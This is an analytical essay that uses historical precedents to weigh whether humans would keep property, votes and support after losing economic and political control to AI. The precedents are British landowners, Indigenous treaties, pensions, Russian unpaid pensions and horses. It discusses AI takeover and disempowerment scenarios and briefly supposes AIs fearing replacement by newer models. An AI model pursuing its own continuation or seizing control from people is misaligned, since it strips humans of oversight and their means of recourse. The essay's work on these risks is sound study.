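In 1870 Britain had the richest and most powerful aristocracy in Europe, according to the London Review of Books' review of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*. The historian Eric Evans estimates that fewer than 14,000 aristocratic and gentry families owned about 70% of Britain around that time. The official land survey figures in Hyder's *The Case for Land Nationalisation* put the holdings of 525 peers at 14.2 million acres, an average of about 27,000 acres each.

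Cheap American wheat and refrigerated food then pushed down farm prices. The historian F. M. L. Thompson found that many landowners' farm incomes fell steeply in the 15 to 20 years after 1878, sometimes by half. Their hold on politics also weakened. The secret ballot of 1872 stopped landlords from checking how their tenants voted, and in 1884 Parliament gave the vote to most men in the countryside.

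In 1909 the House of Lords, where hereditary peers sat by right, rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The government won two elections over the issue and passed the Parliament Act of 1911, after which the Lords could no longer block a budget and could only delay most other laws. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1920 and 80% after the Second World War. By one historian's estimate, a quarter of England's land changed hands between 1917 and 1921.

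Bond and Morton, in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, found that the aristocracy's wealth began to decline only after the First World War, not in the 1870s as historians used to conclude. They used probate records, which value a person's estate at death, for 3,074 hereditary peers. When peers' wealth did fall, so did that of other rich people. The average estate over the whole period was worth about £11.9 million in 2018 prices. Even in 1971, the worst year, the average was about £1.45 million.

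*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) dates the serious decline to the Second World War. Between the wars, governments gave peerages to businessmen who were much richer than the old landed peers, so the average hid the older families' losses. Since the 1980s, peers' estates have recovered to Victorian levels in real terms, though not relative to the rest of the country.

Bond and Morton also report no link between peers' wealth and farmland prices, and infer that peers had moved into other investments early. This inference is less convincing because their figures leave out land held in family settlements, which is how most great families held their estates, so a collapse in land values would barely show up. About a quarter of the peers have no probate record, and some of them may have been too poor to need one. The study is good evidence that peers generally stayed rich,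 but not that the farming slump did them little harm.

Much of the land has stayed in the same hands too. The aristocracy and gentry still own at least 30% of England, according to figures from the writer Guy Shrubsole summarised in ArtsJournal's *Dirty Little Secret*. The true share may be higher, because the ownership of 17% of England is unregistered. Evans's 70% covers all of Britain, so comparing the two numbers gives only a rough idea of the fall. Ownership is even more concentrated in Scotland, where 432 owners hold half of the private land, according to the New Statesman.

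### Does political power outlast economic power?

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) uses British landowners as a warning. They entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, yet lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. According to the essay, landowners knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could set rents that took almost everything tenants produced beyond their own needs, but they didn't know what a factory would earn on the same site. Manufacturers therefore kept most of the gain, reinvested it and overtook the landowners.

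Landowners' political power long outlasted their lead in the economy. They dominated Parliament for most of the nineteenth century, even as industry grew, according to a Macmillan history textbook. Most hereditary peers kept their seats in the Lords until 1999. Bryant's *How the Aristocracy Preserved Their Power* points out that the government still included an earl, a viscount and three hereditary barons in 2017. The essay predicts that, with AI, people's political power would similarly outlast their economic power for a time, and that states would pass on some of the new wealth.

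The British aristocracy is a poor example for the pessimists' rule because it never lost all its economic power. Aristocrats' personal fortunes shrank mostly after 1911, when the Parliament Act ended the Lords' power to block taxes. The Act explains only part of the decline, since two world wars would have raised taxes anyway. But the order of events suggests that aristocrats relied on political power to protect their wealth at least as much as they relied on wealth to hold political power.

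Japan's lords come closer to breaking the rule. From about 1750 many had to borrow from merchants in the big cities to cover their expenses, yet they went on governing and increasingly cancelled their debts. The Meiji government did the same on a larger scale when it took over the domains' debts. How much creditors recovered depended less on their contracts than on how much trouble they could cause. Nakamura estimates that domestic lenders lost about 80% of the value of their loans, and the big Osaka moneylenders who specialised in this business went bankrupt one after another. Foreign lenders got most of their money back in cash. The government also let domains repay what they had borrowed from farmers, because it feared an armed revolt.

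The rule may still be roughly true, but for a reason that gives the pessimist little support. A group with real political power can usually vote itself an income, so it seldom stays poor. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* makes a related point, calling different forms of power "somewhat convertible", as when an oil state hires mercenaries. So the fact that few groups are poor but politically strong doesn't show that people lose their political power when they lose their economic role. Retired people, who vote but mostly do not work, are a better test of that claim.

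One commenter in the same discussion thinks that ordinary people's value as soldiers has protected them more than their value as workers, and that rulers began to treat them well only when firearms made mass armies worthwhile. The samurai fit this view well, since they lost their stipends within four years of the conscription law. Kulveit replies that modern armies could already crush much larger revolts than they face, and that economic power and culture help restrain those armies. If the commenter is right, automated weapons would threaten people's position even if they still had jobs.

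### Why estates lasted longer than stipends

The samurai lost their incomes in under a decade. British landowners declined over two or three generations, which gave families time to sell land, buy shares and find professions for younger sons. Formal compensation made little difference. Japan compensated its samurai with bonds, but most of them were soon poor. Nobody compensated British landowners for lower rents or lost influence, but they could sell their property at the market price, which served them better than bonds served the samurai.

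British landowners also benefited because other people owned the same kind of property under the same rules. A government that confiscated estates would have alarmed every factory owner and shareholder. Death duties applied to all large fortunes, which is probably one reason peers' wealth moved with that of other rich people. In Japan, only the old ruling class received stipends, so the government could cancel them without threatening anyone else's property. In the same years, it was giving farmers and other landowners legal title to their land.

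However, shared rules did not protect the Osaka moneylenders, even though their loans were ordinary contracts. The government needed the money, and the moneylenders could not rebel like the farmers or call on a foreign power.

A basic income that the state paid only to humans would be more like a samurai's stipend than a British landowner's estate. No AI or company would have a similar claim, so a government short of money could cut the income without alarming anyone powerful. Shares in companies would be safer if AIs or other powerful owners held them too.

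### What people would lack among AIs

The samurai and the British landowners gave way to other people, whose ranks they could join. Japan allowed samurai to marry commoners from 1871 and to farm or trade from 1872. In 1895 the Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, an American railway heiress. The wealth gap between Britain's old peerages and the new business ones disappeared over time, according to *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*. People could not marry AIs or have children who were AIs, so any concern AIs had for people would have to come from how people had trained them rather than from kinship.

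Retraining would not help people much either. A ruined samurai could still dig ditches for 24 sen a day, three times what his bonds were likely to pay. AGI would take the office and teaching jobs that the luckier samurai moved into, and good robots would take the digging jobs.

People would not automatically lose their ordinary legal rights. In 1872 Japan's courts began to treat former samurai and commoners alike, and people might likewise keep the right to own property and to sue. But after losing control to AI, they could no longer replace a judge who ignored them, and their rights would protect them much less if AIs settled disputes among themselves outside the courts.

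A LessWrong reader replied to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that peaceful disempowerment need not be bad. The reader argued that eighteenth-century aristocrats could have tried to stop industrialisation to preserve their relative power, and that AIs might deserve control of the future just as human children do. But the aristocrats' descendants could work, vote and invest in the richer society that industry created. Even if AIs deserve control, people's descendants would share in an AI economy only if their property survived, or if whoever controlled the AIs chose to provide for them.

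## Indigenous nations in the Americas: property and treaties facing a stronger power

British landowners lived under the same laws as the people who displaced them, and kept much of their wealth. Indigenous nations in North America had land and written treaties, but they had signed those treaties with a separate society that wanted the land and soon became much stronger. Pessimists cite the loss of that land as a warning to anyone who expects to keep a house or shares once AI is more powerful than people. Some prefer the example of the Aztecs, who were wealthy but could not stop the Spanish from taking what they had.

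The United States offers a fuller record than Mexico. It made hundreds of agreements with Indigenous nations, so historians can follow what happened to its promises as the balance of power shifted.

### Why the treaties began

The colonising powers signed treaties because they could not defeat Indigenous nations in war, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's encyclopedia of the Great Plains. Commonplace's *Indian Treaties Redux* describes how the Iroquois, a confederacy in what is now New York, still had great power to press their interests in colonial talks. *Treaties and Treaty Making* adds that the two sides mixed Native rituals with European protocol. Fur traders also relied on Indigenous hunters, so war hurt their trade.

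While Indigenous nations remained powerful, the law protected their land even against settlers. In 1763 the British king forbade his subjects to buy or settle land west of the Appalachian mountains. Chief Justice John Marshall later explained in *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh*, a Supreme Court case of 1823, that the nations were "too powerful and brave not to be dreaded as formidable enemies", so the Crown had to calm their fears for their property. In 1790 the US Congress declared that no purchase of Indigenous land was valid without a public treaty. Two years later Thomas Jefferson wrote that he would rather send troops against intruding settlers than fight the nations over them, which he considered more just and cheaper.

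### How the terms got worse

The population of the United States grew from nearly 4 million in 1790 to more than 38 million in 1870, while epidemics killed many Indigenous people. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) used a computer to compare the wording of around 600 agreements made between 1784 and 1911, and placed them on a scale from mild to harsh. He found that the terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger. They changed little in 1871, when Congress ended formal treaty-making and gave the House of Representatives more of a say, although historians had seen that year as the turning point.

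He concludes that when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, the particular institutions make little difference to the weaker side. That goes somewhat further than his evidence. The 1871 reform changed which American politicians dealt with the nations, and hardly any of those politicians answered to Indigenous voters. Giving the nations a veto or seats in Congress might have mattered more, but the United States never tried either.

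Force also began to replace purchase. In 1994 the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney modelled the choice between the two. In The American Conservative's summary of their model, better weapons on one side make fighting easier and so more likely, while clear land rights make bargaining easier. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the mostly peaceful period slightly earlier, around 1830.

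Reason's explanation is the standing army that the government set up during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, which gave them a reason to negotiate. Afterwards, soldiers took the risk and taxpayers covered the cost. Autonomous weapons would make force easier still to use, since their owners would not have to risk soldiers' lives.

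Military strength mattered even without fighting. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) used the treaties to test a theory of bargaining under threat and concluded that the government had used its superior strength to push down the price of land. A signed treaty that included payment could therefore still be partly a seizure.

### Rules that settlers made for one another

The 1823 case concerned land that chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations had sold to private buyers in 1773 and 1775. The federal government later sold the same land to William M'Intosh. Marshall accepted that the nations had rightfully possessed the land and that the chiefs had authority to act for them. He still ruled for M'Intosh, because in his view the nations could not pass on a title that an American court would recognise.

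He relied on a rule that European governments had adopted "as between themselves" to avoid fighting over the continent. The government that discovered a territory gained the sole right to acquire it from the inhabitants. The inhabitants had no part in making this rule, yet it reduced their ownership to a right of occupancy. They could keep living on the land but could sell it only to the government that claimed it, which left them little hope of a good price.

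Shared rules had helped protect British landowners, but here they worked against the weaker side. Marshall admitted that it was extravagant to treat discovery as conquest, but held that no court could question the idea because most of the community's property now rested on it. Upholding the nations' full ownership would have cast doubt on the settlers' titles. The losing claim also came from colonists, who had bought land and so had a stake in the nations' rights, but this did not help the nations much.

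Marshall also wrote that conquerors normally leave the conquered their property, because public opinion demands it and a conqueror who ignores public opinion puts his own power at risk. But Marshall, a judge on the stronger side, decided that this rule could not apply to Indigenous people. He called them "fierce savages" whom settlers could neither absorb nor govern.

Politicians also answered to settlers. In 1807 Congress authorised the army to remove squatters, people who settled on land without title to it, but the army rarely did so. Squatters could vote, and by 1841 they had won a permanent right to buy 160 acres of public land at the minimum price. In the 1850s California's senators helped defeat 18 treaties that would have left the state's nations about 8.5 million acres. One senator said the whole US army could not keep miners off the reservations if mining there became profitable.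 The nations lost the land without compensation.

The Cherokee tried to protect themselves by adopting settler institutions. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution and a newspaper, and they took Georgia to court when it claimed their land. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The federal government said it could not protect them, and to justify removing them it relied on a treaty that a minority had signed without the nation's authority. In 1838 the army began marching the Cherokee west, and thousands died.

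### A treaty that required a three-quarters vote

The Kiowa and Comanche had about as strong a written guarantee as a treaty could offer. Under an 1867 treaty, nobody could take any part of the reservation they held in common unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures from the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache, who shared the reservation, for an agreement to sell land. The government's agent certified that there were 562 adult men, so 456 was enough. The agreement also granted land to several named friends of the tribes, including the agent. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts these facts in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903).

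The interior secretary later reported that there were 639 men aged 21 or over, which left the agreement 23 signatures short. The tribes also complained that the interpreters had promised $2.50 an acre, when the agreement paid about $1. Congress dropped the agent's land grant but approved the agreement in 1900, through an amendment to a bill about a reservation in Idaho. When the Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued, the court presumed that Congress had acted in perfect good faith and refused to examine its motives.

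The U.S. Supreme Court observed that Congress could also pass laws that conflicted with treaties with foreign countries. Formally, the Kiowa therefore had much the same protection as France. But the Kiowa, unlike France, could not retaliate, so the same rule left them much worse off.

In 1955 a federal commission awarded the three tribes $2 million for land taken illegally, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)*. In the same year, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a group of 60 to 70 Tlingit in Alaska who wanted the government to pay for timber it had sold from land they claimed. The majority in *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955) held that Indigenous occupation which Congress had never recognised as ownership was "not a property right", so the government could end it without paying. But if Congress had permanently promised land by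 treaty, it had to pay for taking it. Nations with an explicit promise could therefore eventually get compensation, though it came as money rather than land and usually took decades.

### Dividing the reservations after 1887

The Dawes Act of 1887 split reservations into private plots, usually of 40 to 160 acres. The government declared the remaining land surplus and offered it for sale (National Library of Medicine, *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus*). Owners could sell their plots once the government's trusteeship ended, and swindlers took many of the plots. By 1934 the government had divided 118 of 213 reservations, according to *Dawes General Allotment Act*.

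Indigenous nations held 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. *Dawes General Allotment Act* gives 52 million for the later date, which fits the National Library of Medicine's figure of more than 86 million acres lost. By either count, the nations lost over 60% of their remaining land in less than 50 years, and the Kiowa lost more than 90% of theirs.

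The act is a problem for anyone who expects a stronger power's concern to protect weaker people. Western settlers wanted the land, but the main designers were eastern reformers who believed that private farms would help Indigenous people. The nations resisted but could not stop them. Pessimists worry mostly about AI that is indifferent to people, but well-meaning AI could also do serious damage if nobody could correct it. Congress did not reverse the allotment policy until 1934. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, that year's law restored tribal authority over reservations and returned the remaining lands to tribal ownership.

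### How much land the nations lost in total

In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (*Science*, 2021), Farrell, Burow and colleagues tried to measure Indigenous land loss across the contiguous United States. They used treaties, court records, government maps and the nations' own archives to compare each tribe's earliest documented lands with its lands today. Tribes once had a documented presence on about 7.0 million square kilometres and now have a formally recognised presence on about 427,000, a fall of 93.9%.

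Many tribes shared territory, and if shared land is counted once for every tribe that used it, the tribes' total land area fell by 98.9%. Of the tribes in the data, 42.1% have no recognised land. The others have on average 2.6% of their former area, and half of them have 0.4% or less.

These percentages are less exact than they look, though the errors would not change the overall conclusion. The researchers counted a whole county as historical land if a tribe had any territory in it, but measured present lands in much smaller census units. This was reasonable because many nations moved with the seasons and did not keep fixed borders, but it probably exaggerates some losses. Other errors understate the losses. The old records leave out some nations, and the present total includes areas in Oklahoma drawn for census statistics, where other people own much of the land. That total is about 105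 million acres, roughly twice what the nations held in 1934, so it clearly includes land they do not own.

The distance between tribes' old and present lands averaged 239 km, with a median of 131 km. Farrell and colleagues compared every old location with every new one, so even a tribe that kept one corner of a large homeland would show some distance. The Modoc were among those driven furthest. Some were moved from what is now the California-Oregon border to Oklahoma, more than 2,500 km away.

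Indigenous nations' present-day lands have nearly two more days a year above 38°C than their historical lands and get about 23% less rain. They are also 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas, though this disadvantage was probably not deliberate, because many removals took place before anyone in the United States drilled for oil. Results for farming were mixed, because the present lands are drier but also lower and flatter.

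### What survived

The nations survived, and the United States has 325 reservations today. Conditions on them began to improve only when tribes took control of their own resources and decisions, according to the Economic Policy Institute. If that is right, self-government also mattered for welfare, so the Gulf states, whose citizens live comfortably without a vote, are a less reassuring model for humans who have lost control to AI.

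Some of the old treaties also protect tribes more now than they did in 1900. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld the right of tribes in Washington State, under treaties from the 1850s, to up to half of the local salmon catch. In 2020 it ruled in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* that the Creek reservation, which includes most of Tulsa, still existed for purposes of criminal law because Congress had never abolished it. Courts have never overturned *Lone Wolf*, but later rulings set constitutional limits on what Congress can do with tribal property, as EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* notes.

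The treaties still had the same wording, but Indigenous people were now in a stronger position. All of them born in the country became US citizens in 1924, and they later had lawyers, votes and considerable public sympathy. It also helped that a rich country could now honour a treaty without giving up much. *McGirt*, for example, did not take anyone's house. An optimist can reasonably argue that written promises are worth having because they can outlast a period of weakness. But people who had lost control to AI would need some way to regain influence before the promises could help them, and Indigenous Americans regained it partly by joining the society that had dispossessed them.

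A culture can recover even when its people have little political influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, thanks to digital media, new artistic techniques and stronger ties between tribes, yet remain marginal within modern states. They suggest that human culture could end up in a similar position among AIs. This would be much better than extinction, but people would still have little say over the direction of society as a whole.

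### New Zealand and Mexico

New Zealand shows that a treaty can regain more of its force than those in the Americas did. In 1840 the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which guaranteed Māori their lands. The government confiscated large areas after the wars of the 1860s, and in 1877 a judge dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity". But since 1975 a permanent tribunal has heard claims under it, and governments have apologised, returned some land and paid compensation, though only for a small part of the loss. Māori have had guaranteed seats in parliament since 1867 and now make up more than a sixth of the population. Their representation and numbers probably explain more of the difference from the Americas than the treaty's wording does.

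Pessimists who cite the Aztecs tend to leave out that the Spanish had help from local allies and smallpox. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, but thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs, fought beside them. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, the year before it fell. Better weapons alone would probably not have been enough. Tlaxcala kept its own government and some privileges through most of the colonial period, so a weaker group could win protection from a conqueror that had needed its help. A superintelligence might not need such an ally, or might need one only briefly.

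### How far this carries over to AI

Settlers were a growing population of farmers who wanted the land the Indigenous nations lived on. Nobody knows what powerful AIs would want. They might compete with people for land and energy, or they might care about things that people hardly use. The history is good evidence of what a stronger group does when it wants what a weaker one has, but not of how likely such a conflict is between AIs and people. People are also training the AIs and have some chance to shape what the AIs want, whereas Indigenous nations had no part in raising the settlers.

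The legal starting point also differs, in people's favour. Settlers brought their own law, and Indigenous nations were outsiders to it from the beginning. AIs would enter an economy in which every title comes from human law. A court that refused to recognise human ownership would also cast doubt on whatever AIs had bought from people. This is one reason AIs might keep human property rules. But this protection could weaken if most wealth eventually came from deals that AIs had made under their own rules. Human titles could then become inconvenient older claims, as Indigenous claims were for Marshall.

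## Retired people: support without work

Optimists compare people after AGI to pensioners. Retired people do little paid work and could not defend themselves by force, yet workers in rich countries have paid them large sums every month for generations. If AIs treated people the same way, losing a job to AI might feel like retiring early.

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the comparison in a blog post, *Prefer law to values*. He wrote that living among far more capable robots would be like choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so it matters a lot whether the locals respect property and much less whether they share the retiree's values. Hanson had published the idea by 21 October 2009, the date of a reply on another blog, *Just whose side are you on, robo-traitor?*

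In Hanson's version of the argument, retirees live on what they own. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he warned that once robots do nearly all the work, people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. A more recent version, the one that matters for people without much property, relies on the state pension instead. In this version, Americans with six-figure salaries give up roughly 20% of their income to old people they have never met because paying is easier than breaking the law or emigrating, even though they feel no special love for the old.

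### How much workers pay

The United States spent 7.3% of GDP on public pensions in 2023, a little below the OECD average of 8.1%, according to the OECD's *Public expenditure on pensions*. Italy spent 16.1% in 2021. Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, costs the United States another 4.1% of GDP, according to CRFB's *Social Security and Medicare Trustees Release 2026 Reports* (2026).

We can check the 20% figure for an American who earns $100,000. The tax rates below come from the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). In 2025, $572 billion of general federal revenue went to Medicare's cover for doctors and drugs. The third row is a rough estimate of this worker's share, which assumes that people pay in proportion to their wages.

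| Paid on a $100,000 salary | Worker's share only | With employer's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old-age and survivors' pensions | $5,300 | $10,600 |
| Medicare hospital insurance | $1,450 | $2,900 |
| Rest of Medicare, through general taxes | about $4,100 | about $4,100 |
| Total | about $10,900 | about $17,600 |

So 20% is slightly high, but it is close if the employer's share counts. That share probably should count, since economists generally think it comes out of wages. The 20% figure is less accurate for very high earners, because the pension tax stops at $184,500 of earnings. On a salary of $300,000, the two payroll taxes come to just under 10%, even with the employer's share.

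Italians pay much more. Employees and employers together contribute 33% of gross pay to the pension system, but these contributions cover at most three quarters of pension spending, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Workers evidently tolerate a large transfer to people who no longer work.

### Why workers don't vote to stop

The ease of paying explains why any one worker complies, but not why the law requires the payment. About 185 million Americans paid Social Security taxes in 2025, and 62 million people received old-age or survivors' benefits. Workers could outvote pensioners by a wide margin and repeal the tax without anyone having to break the law or leave the country.

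Workers keep paying for pensions partly because they expect to be old themselves. *The Graying of the Median Voter* (Hollanders and Koster, 2011) describes how economists sometimes model pensions as a game between generations. In these models, workers support today's pensioners because the next generation would otherwise refuse to support them in turn. If workers came to believe that their payments had no effect on what they would later receive, their best move would be to pay nothing. In one version, population ageing makes the system less and less attractive until some generation stops paying, and the last generation to contribute gets nothing back. No OECD country had completely dismantled its pensions when Hollanders and Koster wrote.

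Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin, in *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security*, also suggest that the old may do well in politics because most people will grow old, while few will ever change their race, sex or even occupation. The other possible reason is that retired people's time is worth less in the job market, so they give up less in wages when they lobby. Mulligan (2005), in *Political and Economic Forces Sustaining Social Security*, adds that retired people can concentrate on their pensions, while workers also have to worry about the politics of their jobs.

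Workers also have a selfish reason to want the state to pay pensions, because they might have to support their parents if it stopped.

Past contributions give pensioners a moral claim to their benefits. President Franklin Roosevelt said he had put payroll taxes into Social Security so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. Pensioners' legal claim is weaker. The US Supreme Court held in 1960 that workers have no contractual right to future benefits, and Congress can change those benefits. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees expect the main pension fund to run out of reserves in late 2032. Its income would then cover only 78% of promised benefits, and pensions would be cut to match unless Congress acted. Most people expect Congress to act, but more for political reasons than because a court would order it to.

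### How much the grey vote explains

Older people vote at higher rates than any other age group. In the 2024 US election, 74.7% of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with less than half of those aged 18 to 24, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans voted in 2024?* (2025). The Green European Journal reports that over-65s make up 27% of Europeans of voting age.

The evidence that pensions are generous because pensioners vote is surprisingly weak. Hollanders and Koster studied 30 OECD countries from 1980 to 2005. As a country's median age rose, spending on pensions did not rise significantly as a share of GDP, and the amount per retiree fell. When they instead measured ageing by the number of old people relative to those of working age, total spending did rise, but individual pensions still didn't become more generous. This looks more like workers and pensioners sharing the cost of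 ageing than like pensioners using their votes to take more. The study had to use the median age of the whole population instead of the median age of voters, but this seems unlikely to reverse the result.

Undemocratic governments pay pensions too. Germany under the Kaiser, the Soviet Union and Kuwait all set up systems much like those of democracies. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin found in *Social Security and Democracy* that democracy had little effect on pension spending and that, if anything, democracies spent slightly less than similar undemocratic countries. Of nine countries in southern Europe and Latin America, most of which changed regime between 1960 and 1990, only Greece and Chile showed a clear effect, in opposite directions. Pension spending grew slowly under Greece's military junta, but most of the growth in Chile between 1925 and 1980 came under undemocratic governments.

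In *Grey power, pension reforms and the politics of slow growth in Europe*, the political economist Tim Vlandas sees more power in older people's votes. Vlandas points to Britain, where neither main party dares to change the "triple lock", a rule that raises the state pension each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. Both views could be right if votes are better at blocking cuts than at winning increases. Vlandas also mentions the strikes that paralysed France when the government raised the retirement age by two years. But pensioners cannot strike, and the workers who stopped the trains were defending pensions they expected to draw themselves. They could do it because France needed their work.

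Retired people have kept plenty of political influence without working, which counts against the pessimists' rule about political and economic power. But they have kept it in societies where most adults still work and expect to retire one day. Nobody has seen what happens to pensions, or to pensioners' votes, when almost everyone is retired.

### Russia's unpaid pensions

In the 1990s, the Russian state often failed to pay pensioners, even though they made up about 40% of the electorate and had families and a lifetime of past work. In March 1999, about four million of them had to live on the minimum pension of 234 roubles a month (less than $10), and many people's pensions did not arrive at all.

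Kapstein and Milanovic, in *Dividing the Spoils*, explain this with a model in which a government needs the support of either pensioners or the managers and workers of state firms. It can win over managers and workers by selling them those firms cheaply and exempting them from tax, but the exemptions use up the money for pensions:

total pensions = (t − eπ) × GDP

Here t is the official tax rate, π is the share of the economy in private hands, and e is how far the government cuts the tax rate for private firms. If the official rate is 30%, half the economy is private, and the government cuts those firms' rate by 20 points, the money for pensions falls from 30% of GDP to 20%. The government accepts this as long as it gains more votes and campaign money from managers and workers than it loses among pensioners.

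On this account, President Boris Yeltsin's government favoured the managers over pensioners, who were numerous but scattered, often poor and rural, and had no strong lobby. Polish pensioners were about as large a share of the electorate, but Poland had organised unions and farmers who could resist the managers, and pensioners' incomes there rose relative to workers'. The Czech Republic fits the theory less well. It also became a democracy, but by the figures Kapstein and Milanovic cite, its pensioners' incomes fell further relative to workers' than Russian pensioners' incomes did.

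Votes did get pensioners some attention. In April 1996, two months before the presidential election, Yeltsin signed decrees on overdue pensions and on compensating people who had lost their savings to inflation, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Yeltsin Woos Elderly Voters*. He won the election, but by February 1997 the state owed pensioners 17 trillion roubles, about $3 billion, and most of what it still owed that May dated from 1996, the Jamestown Foundation reported.

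In *The health implications of social security failure*, Jensen and Richter (2004) followed the same households before and after the crisis. The poverty rate doubled among pensioners who went unpaid. They ate less, bought less medicine, and were 5% more likely to die in the following two years. Households worked more and sold possessions, but this replaced only a fifth of the lost pension income. In *The mental cost of pension loss*, Kovacheva and Niu (2011) found that people who lived with unpaid pensioners became about as dissatisfied with life as the pensioners themselves.

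Russia's economy was collapsing at the time, and a rich AI economy would have far more to share. But poverty alone doesn't explain the unpaid pensions, because the state was giving away valuable firms and tax exemptions in the same years. A government that depends more on a few owners than on its pensioners can let the pensioners go hungry even while it holds elections. Inflation also wiped out the savings of people who had tried to provide for themselves, so Hanson's version of retirement was no safer there.

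### People who cannot work at all

Hanson thinks people give empathy too much credit for protecting retired people. In *Retiring Humans*, he describes a talk to about 70 retired people, many of whom believed that only empathy stops everyone else from killing them and taking their property. He thinks there are also economic reasons to respect property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* objects that the safety of old people cannot settle how much empathy matters, because law and empathy would both lead us to expect it.

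People with severe disabilities are a better test than retired people of whether countries support people out of concern. Rich countries support most people with severe disabilities for life, although many have never worked and have little political influence. In the 2024 US election, turnout was 48.1% among people who have difficulty looking after themselves and 51.6% among those with cognitive difficulties, compared with 66% among people without a disability.

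The main American disability programme paid 8.2 million people an average of about $19,000 each in 2025, not far below the $23,000 average for old-age and survivors' benefits. Its finances are also sounder, and the trustees expect it to pay in full until at least 2100. But it insures people with a work record, and any worker could need it, so workers protect it out of self-interest, much as they protect pensions. People disabled since childhood depend more on their families and on means-tested benefits, which generally pay less, and they rely mostly on other people's concern.

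Concern for people who depend on others' support has also failed to protect them. Nazi Germany murdered around 250,000 people with disabilities, and its propaganda presented them as a burden on working Germans. Protests by relatives and clergy helped to end the official gassing programme in 1941, though the killing continued by other means. The regime still needed some of the protesters. If humans lost control to AI, those who objected to their treatment would have much less influence than these protesters had.

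### Which supports would carry over to AI

Votes would protect people for as long as the state answered to voters. During a gradual disempowerment, that could be quite a long time, and a basic income that the whole adult population supported might be harder to cut than today's pensions. After loss of control, voting would no longer oblige anyone to pay these benefits.

AIs will not grow old as people do, so they would not need to insure themselves against old age. But they might fear replacement by newer models and so want a rule that protects anyone obsolete, as Guive Assadi suggests in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Hanson similarly suggested that brain emulations, computer copies of human minds, would retire too and become allies of retired humans. Such a rule would help people only if AIs put humans in the same category as outdated AIs. They could easily protect their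 own retirees and leave humans out, as the Gulf states look after citizens but not foreign workers.

Family ties would mostly stop being a reason to support people, except where humans still owned or commanded the AIs. People could still argue that they deserve support because they built the economy and the AIs, but a similar argument did not protect Russian pensioners. AIs could also care about people, if developers managed to train that concern into them and it lasted.

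Taxes to support people who don't work might also be harder to collect from AI companies than from today's workers. A worker who wants to avoid tax has to leave friends and a home, whereas an AI company could run its models in another country. Data centres are hard to move once built, but companies can build new ones wherever taxes are lowest. Proposals to give AIs a stake in the legal system are meant to give them a reason to stay.

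Optimists can point out that supporting people could become very cheap relative to the size of the economy. Paying every American the average old-age benefit of about $23,000 would cost roughly a quarter of GDP today, but only 2.5% in an economy ten times as large. AIs or their owners would then gain much less from cutting these payments than Italian workers would from cutting pensions. This assumes that AI businesses have not priced people out of food and housing.

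The support would also have to last through a great deal of change. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this objection to Hanson on Econlib (2016). Hanson's emulations think so fast that they live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of them had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over 100 generations in that year would be around 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. Caplan's calculation assumes that every generation poses the same independent risk, though an arrangement that had survived 50 generations would probably be safer than a new one. But state pensions have existed for less than 150 years, so their record is too short to show whether such an arrangement could last for thousands of years.

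## Horses, farm animals and pets: treatment that depends on the concern of others

Retired people don't work, but they vote, own houses and have children with jobs. Animals have no vote, property or army. Laws against cruelty protect them, but people wrote those laws out of concern, and no animal can go to court when someone breaks them. People therefore treat animals well only because they need them or care about them, and the results give some idea of how well each motive protects a group that has no power.

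### Horses after the tractor

The number of horses and mules in the United States peaked at about 26.5 million around the time of the First World War. Growing their feed took roughly a quarter of the country's cropland. Cars and trucks then replaced them on the roads, and from the 1920s tractors replaced them in the fields. American farms had about 250,000 tractors in 1920 and more than four million by 1960. By then the number of horses and mules had fallen by nearly 90%, to about three million.

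Demand from armies in the First World War did not save American horses. About 1.3 million American horses and mules served in the war, most of them in foreign armies. Those armies' purchases raised the price of horses and feed, which made cars look like better value.

Horses could not keep their jobs by working for less. The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but that wage would not have covered their feed. People would be in the same position if AI and robots could do a job for less than a worker needs for food and housing.

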